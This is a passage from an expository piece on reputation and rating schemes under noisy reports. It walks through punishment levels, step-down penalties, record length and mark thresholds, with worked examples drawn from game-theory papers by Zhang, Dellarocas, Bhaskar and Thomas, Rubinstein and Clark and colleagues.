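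When a favour costs 1, the deterrent never falls below that cost, because newcomers keep refilling the top group. Even with infinitely many levels, it would be 3.27. If nobody ever left the community, however, the top group would shrink towards nothing as levels were added. At L = 12 the deterrent would be 0.82, less than the lowest cost of a favour in these examples, and even people in good standing would stop helping one another.

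Rule A avoids this problem because everyone, including people at the bottom, helps members at the top. The reward for good standing therefore stays at 10 however few people have it. But that help has to come from people who receive none themselves, and they give up when regaining good standing takes too long.

### Punishment for life

If nobody leaves, the steady-state share of members at the top is (1 − ε)^L, the chance that a member's last L reports were all correct. With an error rate ε of 20%, that share is 51% for L = 3 and 11% for L = 10.

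In the extreme case of permanent punishment, a fifth of the members still in good standing lose it each period, and nobody regains it. After ten periods 11% are left, and after twenty 1%. More accurate reports only delay this outcome. At an error rate of 1%, 37% of members are still in good standing after 100 periods, but fewer than 1% after 500. Xiao and van der Schaar (2013), in *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring*, make this objection to schemes that give a defector the lowest rating forever. Such schemes work when reports are perfect, but with errors everyone eventually gets the lowest rating.

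Turnover prevents a complete collapse, but only by replacing people whose records have gone bad. With lifelong punishment, the share in good standing settles at

α / [1 − (1 − α)(1 − ε)]

With a 20% error rate, that is 36% if a tenth of members leave each period and 5% if a hundredth do. So long membership does the most harm under this kind of punishment, even though it should help cooperation by giving members more future benefits to lose.

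Allowing people a few bad reports before the lifelong punishment starts doesn't change the outcome if they live long enough. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) points out that with any fixed threshold of K bad reports, almost everyone has a bad record if players are sufficiently long-lived. Two partners cooperate only if both have good records, so the share of meetings with mutual cooperation is the square of the share of good records, as under Rule B.

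Because the records are first-order, justified defections also count against a player. As more records go bad, players with good records meet more people they are supposed to defect against, so their own records go bad faster.

One of Clark and colleagues' numerical examples has a threshold of one, so a single mark makes a record bad. A fifth of the population dies and is replaced each period, and 2% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections. If defecting on people with bad records left no mark, 93% of the population would have good records in the steady state. Because those defections do leave a mark, only 25% have good records, hardly more than the 20% who have just been born. Recording errors start the damage, but nearly all of the rest comes from people who get marks for defecting when the strategy requires it.

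### Why no full-reset scheme can be fully efficient

Short punishments reduce the loss from errors, but no choice of length or behaviour rule removes it. Zhang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that if ε is above zero, the welfare of the best full-reset scheme is less than b − c.

When reports contain errors, no scheme can reach full welfare, b − c. Suppose one did. As long as some members stay from one period to the next, errors put a positive share of people at every level. Full welfare requires that every request gets help, so people at every level must help people at every level. But then a person at level 0 receives the same treatment as a person at the top, and nobody has a reason to avoid level 0. The left-hand side of the incentive constraint is zero, which is less than c, so self-interested members would refuse to help. If no members stay, they can't be punished later,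 so nobody helps.

This argument applies whenever errors leave some people with each label and behaviour depends only on the labels, even if the reset doesn't go all the way to zero. A step-down or a random punishment can reduce the loss, but deterrence still requires refusing some people with bad labels, and in a community of cooperators those people are innocent.

The same proposition gives a guarantee in the other direction. Rule A with two levels works whenever

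c ≤ δ(1 − 2ε)b

and its welfare is [1 − (1 − α)ε](b − c). The best scheme must do at least as well. In the standard example, the highest cost that two levels can support is 4.32, compared with 7.2 if reports were correct.

When errors and turnover are rare and members are patient, this simple scheme gets close to full efficiency. With β = 0.99, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, it achieves 99% of the maximum and works for favours where the giver loses up to 9.6 and the recipient gains 10. Accurate reports keep the number of wrongly punished people low, while patience and low turnover allow the scheme to sustain favours that require a large sacrifice. If the sacrifice is small, accurate reports are almost enough on their own.

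Zhang and colleagues also identify cases in which no full-reset scheme can produce any cooperation. The largest possible difference between two members' payoffs in one period is b + c, when one gets help without giving any and the other does the reverse. Even if that difference lasted forever, a member's expected loss from refusing to help could not exceed δ(1 − 2ε)(b + c) / [1 − δ(1 − ε)]. Cooperation is impossible if this bound is less than c. The bound is loose. With β at 0.5 and the other values as before, two levels are enough for costs up to 2.7 and cooperation is certainly impossible above 7.3, but the proposition doesn't cover the costs in between.

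### Does patience eventually remove the loss?

The discount factor doesn't appear in the welfare formula for Rule A. More patient members can sustain more demanding favours, but under the same rule, their patience doesn't change how many of them are in bad standing at any time.

Xiao and van der Schaar tried to avoid this by letting the behaviour rule change over time. In their model, each user has one of two ratings. In each period, the platform announces one of three plans: everyone helps everyone, users help only those whose rating is at least as high as their own, or nobody helps. Reports are wrong with probability ε, as in the full-reset model.

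They first tested fixed schemes, in which the plan depends only on how many users currently have each rating. For a platform with five users, b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 10%, they tried all 729 such schemes with each of 14,641 ways of updating the ratings. The best combination achieved 69% of the maximum welfare at δ = 0.7 and 72% at δ = 0.99. Raising δ further to 0.9999 made no difference.

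Their alternative also uses the platform's history. The platform tracks two numbers, the future payoffs it has promised to users with high ratings and to users with low ratings. If these are high enough, it announces that everyone should help everyone, even if several users have low ratings. Otherwise, when users' ratings differ, it announces the second plan, under which users with high ratings refuse to help those with low ones. It then updates the two promises and repeats the calculation in the next period. The same mix of ratings can therefore lead to punishment in one period and none in another.

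With this flexibility, patience does help. The more users care about the future, the less often the platform has to carry out the punishment to deter defection. Xiao and van der Schaar prove that for any error rate below one half, welfare can come as close to b − c as the designer likes if δ is close enough to 1. Welfare never reaches b − c, because that would require everyone to help everyone all the time, the same obstacle as in Proposition 1.

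This result requires the second plan. If the platform can only switch between universal help and universal refusal, it punishes users with high ratings along with everyone else, and a loss remains however patient users are. Under the second plan, users with high ratings do better than under universal help, because they get help from everyone and give it only to each other. Part of what the punished users lose therefore goes to users with high ratings instead of being wasted.

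The proof also requires that complying users with a high rating nearly always keep it. In the five-user example, the probability of keeping it has to be above 92.3%. With 1,000 users and the same b and c, it has to be above 99.97%. At a 10% error rate, this means that at most one bad report in 300 can lower a high rating. Members of a large community would probably have to be extremely patient for such a rare punishment to deter them.

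## Do more reputation levels help?

Extra levels lowered welfare under Rule A and Rule B because both rules withhold help until a member is back at the top level, so each added level lengthened the punishment. But a community can add levels without making anyone wait longer for help. If it can also choose a new behaviour rule each time it adds a level, the best welfare it can achieve never falls and often rises.

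### Why an extra level can't hurt

Zhang and colleagues prove this for full-reset schemes in their Proposition 2. Suppose a community has found its best rule for levels 0 to L and then adds level L + 1. It can give people at the new level the same instructions as people at level L, and tell all members to treat the two levels alike.

The old top group then splits in two, because members at level L move up after another good report. The shares at the lower levels stay the same, since they depend only on turnover and errors. Everyone gives and receives as much help as before. A member who wrongly refuses a request still risks falling to level 0 and needs as many good reports as before to regain the same treatment. So members have the same reasons to comply, and welfare doesn't change. The community may find a better rule that uses the new level, and it can keep the old rule if it doesn't.

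The losses under Rule A don't contradict this. Under that rule, members help only people at the top level, so who gets help changes whenever the top level does. When a third level is added, people at level 1 no longer receive help, and welfare falls from 7.38 to 6.21. If members kept helping them, welfare would stay at 7.38.

The proposition covers only the best rule, which gets harder to find as levels are added. A rule specifies what the helper does for every pair of levels, so there are 16 possible rules for two levels, 512 for three, 65,536 for four and more than 33 million for five. Zhang and colleagues computed optimal rules for at most four levels.

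### What a third level is good for

With two levels, a community has few ways to adjust how harshly it treats people at level 0. In the standard example, 18% of members are at level 0 and 82% are at the top level. If only the 18% refuse people at level 0, the deterrent is 0.70, which is too weak when a favour costs 1. If the 82% refuse them instead, the deterrent is 3.62, as in the best two-level rule, which is far more than necessary.

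A third level splits the members into groups of 18%, 13% and 69%. The community can ask the two lower groups to refuse people at level 0, while members at the top level help everyone. Someone at level 0 has a 31% chance of being refused, down from 82%. The deterrent is 1.21, still above the cost of helping, and welfare rises from 7.67 to 8.50, out of a possible 9. An isolated bad report puts a member at risk of refusal for one period under either scheme, so the extra level makes the punishment milder without changing its length.

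How much a third level helps depends on the cost of a favour:

| Cost of helping | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best welfare, two levels | 9.19 | 7.67 | 6.82 | 5.97 | 4.92 |
| Best welfare, three levels | 9.28 | 8.50 | 7.01 | 6.13 | 4.92 |
| Welfare if everyone always helped | 9.50 | 9.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |

When a favour costs 0.5, even a small chance of refusal deters defection, so under the best three-level rule only people at level 1, the smallest group, refuse. When a favour costs 4, everyone has to refuse people at level 0, and the third level adds nothing. The third level allows finer adjustment but doesn't strengthen the deterrent, since cooperation becomes impossible at a cost of 4.32 with either two or three levels.

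A rule tuned to one error rate can fail at another. The three-level rule for a cost of 1 would stop working if the error rate fell from 20% to 10%. Only 16% of members would then be at the two lower levels, too few to carry out the punishment, and the deterrent would fall to 0.85, below the cost. The best two-level rule would still work, with a deterrent of 5.29. A community that doesn't know its error rate may therefore prefer a two-level rule, even though its best possible welfare is lower.

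### Losing some levels instead of all of them

Under a step-down scheme, a member who receives a bad report drops M levels, or as many as they have left. If M equals L, the scheme is a full reset.

Take three levels (L = 2) and a step-down of one. In each period, a member has a 72% chance of staying in the community and getting a correct report, an 18% chance of staying and getting a false one, and a 10% chance of leaving. The newcomers who replace those who leave start at the top. In a steady state, the shares satisfy

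η(0) = 0.18[η(0) + η(1)]

η(1) = 0.72η(0) + 0.18η(2)

η(2) = 0.72[η(1) + η(2)] + 0.1

The solution puts 4% of members at level 0, 17% at level 1 and 79% at level 2. With a step-down of two, which here is a full reset, the shares are 18%, 13% and 69%. So the larger step-down raises the share of members below the top from 21% to 31%. (Zhang and colleagues print their general inequality for these cumulative shares the wrong way round, but draw the right conclusion from it in the next sentence.)

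A small step-down also makes extra levels much less harmful under Rule A. An isolated bad report then leads to one period without help, however many levels there are. At a cost of 1, the two kinds of scheme compare as follows:

| Top level L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, full reset | 7.38 | 6.21 | 5.37 | rule fails |
| Welfare, step-down of one | 7.38 | 7.14 | 7.10 | 7.09 |
| Deterrent at level 0, full reset | 4.32 | 2.49 | 1.43 | 0.83 |
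| Deterrent at level 0, step-down of one | 4.32 | 2.71 | 1.72 | 1.09 |

With three or more levels, the milder step-down punishment gives higher welfare than a full reset and a stronger deterrent at level 0, where members are hardest to deter. Under a full reset, one false report wipes out everything a member has earned since reaching the bottom, so each good report is worth less. Under the step-down, a member usually keeps part of that progress. The step-down is a weaker deterrent at the top level (4.71 versus 6.81 under a full reset for L = 2), but members there had more than enough reason to comply.

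Two levels are still the best choice under Rule A, because the rule treats everyone below the top alike.

### How the best step-down depends on the cost of helping

Zhang and colleagues compare step-downs of one, two and three in a scheme with four levels. They begin with a fixed rule, under which members help anyone at their own level or higher. With the standard numbers, their equations give:

| Step-down M | 1 | 2 | 3 |
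|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the top | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Welfare | 7.43 | 6.65 | 6.36 |
| Deterrent at the top level | 3.96 | 5.62 | 6.36 |
| Deterrent at level 0 | 2.07 | 2.12 | 1.77 |

They report that a larger step-down lowers welfare and strengthens the incentive to cooperate. In the numbers here, welfare does fall, and the incentive does strengthen for members at the top. But they measure the incentive by the weakest deterrent at any level. Here that is the deterrent at level 0, which is strongest at M = 2. If a favour cost 2 instead of 1, step-downs of one and two would still keep everyone helping, but the full reset would fail at level 0. So even under this fixed rule, a larger step-down can make a working scheme fail.

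Zhang and colleagues then let the community choose the best rule for each step-down. Welfare and the incentive no longer rise or fall steadily as M increases, because each step-down has a different rule. The best step-down rises from one to two to three as favours become more costly, until no cooperation is possible. They explain that more costly favours need a stronger deterrent.

The full reset was the first to fail in the fixed-rule results, but it does better when the deterrent has to be strong. This is probably because a full reset leads to only one period without help if members refuse only people at level 0. With a step-down of one, a member at the top lands at the level just below. To punish that member at once, the community has to refuse everyone at that level too, including those on their way back up.

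### How many ratings should a seller's record show?

Online marketplaces face a related choice about how many past ratings to publish. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) studies a seller whose record shows the number of bad ratings among N recent ones, as in a simplified eBay profile. The best result the seller can achieve does not depend on N.

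In each period, the seller auctions one item and receives the money before deciding whether to provide honest service. Buyers care only about quality and place no value on a bad item. Honest service is costly and doesn't always prevent a bad outcome. After each sale, the new rating replaces one of the N old ratings at random, so neither the seller nor the buyers can predict when a particular bad rating will disappear. Buyers see only the total number of bad ratings.

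Suppose a good item is worth 10 to the second-highest bidder, who sets the price, and honest service costs the seller 4. Buyers get a bad item 10% of the time from an honest seller and 90% of the time from a cheat, and δ is 0.99. In the best equilibrium, a seller with no bad ratings is always honest, and each bad rating lowers the price that buyers are willing to pay:

| Ratings in the record, N | 1 | 10 | 50 |
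|---|---|---|---|
| Average periods a bad rating stays | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Fall in price per bad rating | 5.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Average profit per period, starting with a clean record | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Cheating saves the seller 4 and raises the chance of a bad rating by 80 percentage points. To deter cheating, a bad rating must therefore cost the seller 5 in present value, since 80% of 5 is 4. The seller loses this amount all at once if the record is short and gradually if it is long. An honest seller gets a bad rating in 10% of sales and so loses an average of 0.5 per sale either way. If buyers could trust the seller to be honest, the seller's profit would be 5.

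Dellarocas proves that no equilibrium does better than this, even if the site publishes every rating the seller has received. The loss comes from bad ratings that honest sellers receive, and more history doesn't prevent those. The journal version, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005), reaches the same conclusion and adds that it holds approximately when many buyers choose among competing sellers.

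Buyers' rating mistakes increase the loss. If 5% of buyers report the opposite of what they received, an honest seller gets a bad rating in 14% of sales and a cheat in 86%. The average loss rises from 0.5 to 0.78 per sale, again however long the record is.

A longer record does have one disadvantage. For this equilibrium to exist, the ratio of the item's value to the cost of honest service must exceed

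[δ + N(1 − δ)] / [δ(q − p)²]

where p and q are the chances of a bad outcome from an honest seller and from a cheat. In the example, the ratio is 2.5. It has to be above 1.58 for a single rating, 1.72 for ten and 2.35 for fifty. The requirement is stricter for long records because the seller loses part of the money much later, when it matters less. For a seller who trades very often, δ is close to 1 and the length of the record hardly affects the requirement.

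Dellarocas finds some support for the model in eBay's ratings. If 1% of honest sales go wrong, the model predicts that about 0.98% of ratings will be negative. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's sample of 36,233 transactions, fewer than 1% of buyers' ratings were negative or neutral. This evidence is weak because, as Dellarocas acknowledges, dissatisfied buyers may have kept quiet for fear that the seller would retaliate.

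### When showing more detail destroys the punishment

In Dellarocas's model, a longer record is nearly harmless, but Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, find a case in which more precise records make cooperation impossible. In their model, people meet at random and decide whether to trust each other, and records of past defaults disappear after a fixed time. Temporarily excluding defaulters should give people a reason to be trustworthy, but people gain by trusting a defaulter whose record is about to be cleared, which undermines the exclusion.

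Suppose, for example, that borrowing is worth 4 per period to someone who repays, that keeping the lender's money brings an extra 6, and that δ is 0.9. As in the earlier exclusion example, a defaulter loses 3.6 from one period without loans and 6.84 from two, so deterring default takes two periods of exclusion. Some borrowers default through bad luck, so there are always a few defaulters.

Suppose lenders can see exactly when each default happened. Boris defaulted two periods ago, and his record will be clean next period. If he gets a loan now and repays it, he can borrow as normal from then on. If he defaults, he faces two more periods of exclusion. He has exactly as much to lose as someone with a clean record, so he will repay. A lender who realises this will profit by lending to him.

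Once lenders do this, exclusion lasts only one period. Borrowers with clean records then gain 6 by defaulting and lose only 3.6, so they default and lending breaks down.

Keeping records for three periods doesn't help. Lenders would start lending to people in their third period after a default, which would leave two periods of exclusion. But people in their second period would then be one period away from normal treatment, so lenders would start lending to them too. The same reasoning applies to records of any finite length.

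The solution is to show lenders less. Suppose they can see that someone defaulted in the past two periods, but not when. About half of these people defaulted one period ago, like Ana. If a lender gives Ana a loan, she can expect to be excluded next period even if she repays, because her earlier default will still be on record. A new default adds only one more period of exclusion, two periods from now. That lowers her future payoff by 3.24, less than the 6 she gains by defaulting, so she defaults again.

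Boris would still repay, but lenders can't tell him from Ana. If a lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 10 from a default, lending to someone with a marked record loses 4.5 on average. Lenders therefore refuse both of them, and the two-period exclusion holds. Bhaskar and Thomas describe this as adverse selection that the record system creates. Recent defaulters have less to lose, even if they are no less honest by nature than other borrowers, and their presence keeps lenders away from others with marked records.

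### A weakness in the single-rating record

Bhaskar and Thomas's result applies to purifiable equilibria, meaning those that survive when each person's payoffs vary slightly in ways that others can't see. This requirement rules out cooperation that depends on people who are indifferent between actions choosing them in just the right proportions.

Dellarocas's equilibrium relies on such choices. With a single rating and the numbers above, a seller is always honest after a good rating but only 37% of the time after a bad one, so buyers pay less to a seller with a bad rating. But each new rating completely replaces the old one, so it leads to the same future whatever the old rating was. Sellers with good and bad ratings therefore gain equally from being honest, and they behave differently only because they are indifferent between being honest and cheating.

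A single rating would no longer keep sellers honest if the cost of honest service varied a little from sale to sale and only the seller knew it. A seller with a good rating and a seller with a bad one would both be honest whenever the cost was below the same cut-off. Buyers would then have no reason to pay them different prices, so a bad rating would not hurt a seller, and sellers would have no reason to be honest. A record of two or more ratings avoids this particular problem, because the effect of a new rating depends on which old ratings are still there. So although one rating is as efficient as fifty in Dellarocas's model, a site probably shouldn't rely on just one.

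### Why the models disagree

The main difference is whether people gain by dealing with someone they are supposed to punish. In the gift-giving game, nobody gains by breaking the rule to help a person at level 0, since helping brings no immediate return and risks a bad report. The community can therefore add a level and tell everyone to ignore it, which is all the proof of Proposition 2 requires.

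A lender, by contrast, profits from a loan to someone who will repay. The lenders in the example also have no reputation of their own to protect. They will use any information that helps them find good borrowers, even if they would all be better off without it. If a lender who dealt with an excluded borrower also got a bad label, as in Kandori's scheme, exact dates might do no harm. But the record-keeper would then have to monitor lenders as well as borrowers.

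Buyers in Dellarocas's model act in their own interest when they bid less for a seller with bad ratings, because that seller is more likely to cheat. They don't need a threat to make them carry out the punishment. The price can also fall a little with each bad rating, so the same total loss can come quickly or slowly. A lender who can only accept or refuse a borrower can't adjust the punishment this way.

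Dellarocas assumes that buyers know a seller's costs and abilities. But many buyers also read ratings to find out whether a seller is competent, and they learn little about that from one recent rating. Dellarocas leaves this case open, so the result doesn't show that marketplaces should delete long histories. Bhaskar and Thomas's result gives a more definite reason for a loan register to show less when nobody holds its lenders accountable. The register can show that a borrower defaulted recently but hide the date.

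## Can a scheme overlook some bad reports and still deter defection?

A scheme can overlook most bad reports and still deter defection, because would-be defectors care about the average loss that follows a bad report. If only some reports lead to punishment, each punishment has to be heavier. A community can therefore shorten punishment, apply it only some of the time, or wait until several bad reports have built up, and these options differ in how many innocent people they hurt.

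### Short and likely, or long and rare?

In a hypothetical lending club that records repayments, access to loans is worth b = 10 per period to a member who repays, and a member who defaults gains an extra 5.4. One report in twenty is wrong, so defaulting raises the chance of a bad report from 5% to 95%, a difference of 1 − 2ε = 0.9. A bad report must therefore lead to an average loss of 6 to cancel the gain from defaulting, since 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

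After each bad report, the club draws lots. With probability φ, lenders refuse the member for T periods, and otherwise nothing happens. Suppose that lenders respect the exclusion, and that members who have no loan can't get another bad report. The average loss, valued today, is then

10φ(δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, one period of exclusion reduces a defector's payoff by 9 in present value, so it must follow at least two in three bad reports to deter defection. Twenty periods reduce the payoff by 79, so exclusion needs to follow only one bad report in thirteen.

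If nobody leaves the club, the share of members serving a wrongful exclusion is about εφT, where ε is the chance of a false report, φ is the chance that a false report leads to exclusion, and T is the length of the exclusion.

| Length of exclusion, T | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from one exclusion, valued today | 9.0 | 36.9 | 79.1 |
| Probability of exclusion needed, φ | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
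| Bad reports overlooked | 33% | 84% | 92% |
| Members wrongly excluded | 3.3% | 4.1% | 7.6% |

The club with the longest exclusion overlooks the most bad reports, but it also has the most innocent people excluded at any given time. The twentieth period of exclusion does little to deter an impatient member, who values that future loss at only 1.2 today, yet an innocent member who is still excluded when it arrives loses the full 10.

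The best choice here is the shortest exclusion that would deter default if it were certain, with φ, the probability that a bad report leads to exclusion, set as low as deterrence allows. Excluding everyone with a bad report for one period would create a loss of 9 when 6 is enough, and would exclude about 5% of members instead of 3.3%. If deterrence required a loss of 12, one period would be too short even if exclusion were certain. Two periods with φ = 0.70 would work but would wrongly exclude 7% of members, while twenty periods would exclude 15%.

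These figures don't include the risk of further false reports after members return. That risk makes good standing less valuable and weakens each of the three deterrents by 3%, so φ would have to be slightly higher in each case.

A member with a clean record would be indifferent between the three versions, because false reports are equally common in each and lead to the same average discounted loss. Dellarocas's seller was indifferent to the length of the record for the same reason. The long exclusion looks worse only when we count everyone's losses in a typical period equally, as the welfare figures in the earlier sections do.

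### When length makes no difference

Members may care less about the future because they are impatient or because they expect to leave. The table assumes that they are impatient and never leave. If they were instead perfectly patient but a tenth of them left each period, δ would still be 0.9, and each punishment length would require the same φ as in the table to deter default.

But departures now clear bad records too. Only 12% of members stay long enough to complete a twenty-period exclusion, and newcomers with clean records replace the others. The share of members wrongly excluded becomes about

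εφ(δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

This contains the same sum as the deterrent. The club needs φ times that sum to equal 0.6 for any punishment length, so the share of members wrongly excluded is always about 3%.

Most communities are probably somewhere in between. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, as in the earlier sections, the shares are 3.8% for one period, 5.3% for five and 9.2% for twenty. Long punishment is therefore worse only to the extent that members are impatient. This assumes that, unlike under Rule B, the reward for good standing doesn't shrink as more people are excluded.

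More patience helps only up to a point. As δ approaches 1, the loss from an exclusion approaches 10T, so the club needs φT to be 0.6. About 3% of members are then wrongly excluded, whatever combination of length and probability the club uses to reach 0.6. To get below 3%, the club has to stop treating each bad report separately.

### Waiting until a record is unreasonably bad

A lottery treats a member's tenth bad report in the same way as the first, although ten are much stronger evidence of cheating. *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) uses the whole record instead. In one of its examples, a driver has a broken headlight, and the court can see that the light is out but not whether the driver knew. In a single case, the court must either punish some unlucky drivers or let careless ones off. If the same driver may come back many times, the court can do better by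 considering the driver's whole record.

Under Rubinstein's policy, the court punishes an offence only if the driver's past rate of offences is higher than accidents can reasonably explain. If accidents happen with probability p, the court tolerates a rate of p plus an allowance of

√(2kp(1 − p) · ln ln t / t)

after t periods, where k is any number above 1. With p at 5% and k at 1.1, the court tolerates a rate of 9.0% after 100 periods, 6.4% after 1,000 and 5.5% after 10,000.

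The allowance has to shrink at about the right speed. With no allowance, an honest driver's rate would repeatedly rise above 5% by chance, and the court would punish that driver infinitely often. With a fixed allowance of two percentage points, a driver could deliberately offend in an extra 1% of periods forever, and the court would punish them only a finite number of times. Under Rubinstein's allowance, the court punishes an honest driver only a finite number of times, and deliberate offences can't raise a driver's long-run average payoff.

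This result depends on perfect patience. Rubinstein's drivers care only about their average payoff over an infinite future, which no finite number of gains or punishments can change. Over the first 100 periods, an honest driver can expect five accidental offences, but the court tolerates almost nine. An impatient driver would therefore want to commit about four deliberate offences as well.

### A fixed number of bad reports

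GrimK (Clark et al., 2020), the lifelong threshold scheme from the earlier sections, uses a fixed number K instead of a rate. Each recorded defection adds a mark to a player's record, and two players cooperate only if both have fewer than K marks.

A threshold that is too low ruins nearly everyone's record over a long life, but one that is too high lets players with clean records defect many times before they are punished.

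Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, give an example with K = 5. Each player has a 90% chance of surviving each period, and 10% of cooperative acts go on the record as defections. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is g = 0.4, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is l = 2.8. Their formulas also show what other thresholds would do:

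| Threshold K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players with good records | 11% | 23% | 37% | 55% | 90% | 98% |
| Expected loss from defecting with a clean record | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Expected gain from protecting a record one mark short of K | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 2.69 | 3.89 |

Players with clean records cooperate with each other only if the value in the second row is above 0.4, which rules out thresholds of one, two, three and six. Of the remaining two, a threshold of five leads to mutual cooperation in 81% of meetings, compared with 30% for a threshold of four.

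One extra mark makes such a difference because justified defections also add marks, so everyone collects them more slowly when fewer people have bad records. (This feedback can also give a single threshold several steady states.)

The loss in the second row is

(1 − μ) · (1 − ε)μ / [1 − (1 − ε)μ]

where μ is the share of players with good records. The first factor is the chance that a newcomer lives long enough to collect K marks. If they don't, an early defection never hurts them. If they do, they lose their good record one mark sooner, and the second factor is roughly the number of cooperative meetings they miss as a result.

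With K = 5, a player has a 10% chance of using up the allowance and then misses 4.3 cooperative meetings, an expected loss of 0.43 meetings. With K = 6, good standing is worth more, at 7.6 meetings per mark, but only 1.8% of players live long enough to lose it. With K = 3, 63% of players lose it, but each mark is worth only half a meeting because there are so few good partners.

### How much cooperation a threshold can support

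The third row of the table covers a player with K − 1 marks who meets someone with a bad record. GrimK requires the player to defect, even though defecting adds the final mark. If the good record is too valuable to give up, the player will cooperate instead and accept the loss of l. With l = 2.8, a threshold of six would fail for this reason as well.

This temptation also limits how common good records can be. Suppose that errors are very rare and lives very long. A player one mark short of K can expect to meet μ/(1 − μ) good partners before the next bad one, and gets 1 from each. By defecting now, the player gives up those meetings, and by cooperating with the defector, the player loses l. The player therefore defects only if μ/(1 − μ) < l, or equivalently μ < l/(1 + l).

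In the same limit, players with clean records cooperate only if μ is greater than g. Both conditions can hold only if

g < l/(1 + l)

If g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, then l/(1 + l) is about 0.71, so the condition holds. Clark and colleagues prove that the right K can then bring the share of good records arbitrarily close to 71%. At that share, only about 51% of meetings are between two people with good records, and the rest end in mutual defection, although hardly any reports are wrong.

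The gift-giving game played in both directions never meets the condition, because g and l are equal and l/(1 + l) is always less than l. With b = 10 and c = 1, g and l are both 1/9, but l would have to be above 1/8.

Counting marks differently, for instance by making a record bad as soon as the share of defections in it becomes too high, wouldn't raise the limit. Clark and colleagues prove that as lives become long and errors rare, no strategy with permanently bad records can do better than GrimK.

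Another simulation of the K = 5 example replaced 5% of the population with players who use a different threshold and stop cooperating after their own first mark. These players do well at first, because others still cooperate with anyone who has fewer than five marks. But they soon reach five marks themselves, and their payoffs fall. Newcomers in the simulation are more likely to copy strategies with high payoffs, so this strategy dies out.

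GrimK's lifelong punishment would probably do worse among impatient people. Players in this model discount the future only because they may die, and death also removes bad records. Longer punishments did no harm in the lending club under the same condition.

### What richer records add

In their 2021 paper, Clark and colleagues find much more cooperation with second-order records, which also show what the partner did. A community can use these records to tell justified defection from cheating, and temporary punishment is enough to deter defection.

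In their strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, everyone starts in good standing. Players in good standing cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, and players in bad standing always defect. A player in good standing stays there after a recorded outcome of mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Any other recorded outcome puts the player in bad standing until they have completed T mutual defections.

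When lives are long and errors are rare, this deters defection if T is greater than g. One period is enough if g is 0.5, and three if g is 2.5. Nearly everyone is in good standing at any time, compared with at most 71% under GrimK in the earlier example. The strategy also works when g and l are equal, as in the gift-giving game.

The scheme is harsh on victims. A player who cooperates and meets an unexpected defection also falls into bad standing, because the record shows cooperation with a defector. This happens even if the partner had a good record, because the update can't depend on that record. It does little harm as long as such outcomes are rare.

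First-order records can also do better than GrimK if they show when each mark occurred. Clark and colleagues use a method called threading, in which players look only at what their partner did N periods ago, 2N periods ago, and so on. A mark is still permanent, but it affects only one period in every N.

Suppose players have a 99.9% chance of surviving each period, and 0.1% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections. If a single mark made a record bad in every later period, only 0.1% of players would have good records. With N = 800, the formulas give 99.6% good records in any period. A defector then expects to lose the value of about 0.8 of a cooperative meeting, which is enough to deter defection if g is 0.5.

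The loss has to stay below 1 because punishment spreads marks. Each time someone with a bad record is due for punishment, their partner has to defect and gets a mark too. If a bad record led to more than one such meeting on average, bad records would multiply. Threading therefore works when g is less than both 1 and l. It can bring cooperation close to 100% when g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, so GrimK's limit of 71% comes partly from ignoring dates.

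For g of 1 or more, Clark and colleagues find that first-order records can sustain cooperation only if l is greater than g + g². If g is 1.5, for example, l must be above 3.75. They exclude equilibria in which two partners could both gain by agreeing to act differently. Their solution uses the temptation that limits GrimK by having players on their last mark cooperate with everyone, even defectors. These players therefore keep their good records for longer, and others have fewer occasions to defect and collect marks.

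Cooperation is easier if either partner can call off the meeting and doing so leaves both with less than mutual cooperation would. Walking away then punishes someone with a bad record, but nobody gains by walking away from a cooperator. The community can count defections as marks and leave refusals to deal unpunished, so first-order records are enough. Many online marketplaces probably fit this description better than the plain prisoner's dilemma, since a buyer can usually choose not to buy.

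### Letting punishment depend on recent history

The lending club couldn't get below 3% wrongful exclusions, because each false report triggered a separate punishment with the same probability. Xiao and van der Schaar identify the same problem in rating systems with two labels and a fixed rule. If such a system punishes less often, each punishment must be harsher, so the loss remains however patient the participants are.

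In the simulations with a 10% error rate, the lowest workable probability that a user would lose their high rating after a bad report fell from 0.8 at δ = 0.7 to 0.3 at δ = 0.999. It was still 0.3 at δ = 0.99999.

They probably overstate the loss, however. They report that the best fixed rule in their five-user example reached only 72% of maximum welfare. But under one of the rules they tested, users always help anyone whose rating is at least as high as their own, and every bad report leads to a low rating. Calculating directly from their payoffs gives about 92% of the maximum for this rule, and users have good reason to follow it at δ = 0.7. Fixed rules therefore probably lose much less than 28% of maximum welfare.

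Their own scheme avoids this by tracking the future payoffs that the platform has promised to users with high and low ratings. When others refuse to help users with low ratings, those users get less than the platform promised them for that period. The platform therefore owes them more later and can overlook the next group of low ratings.

In a simulation with ten users, six had low ratings in period 3, and the platform told users with high ratings to refuse to help them. In period 5, seven had low ratings, but the platform told everyone to help everyone because it had just carried out a punishment. A fixed rule that punished whenever fewer than half of the users had high ratings would have punished in both periods.

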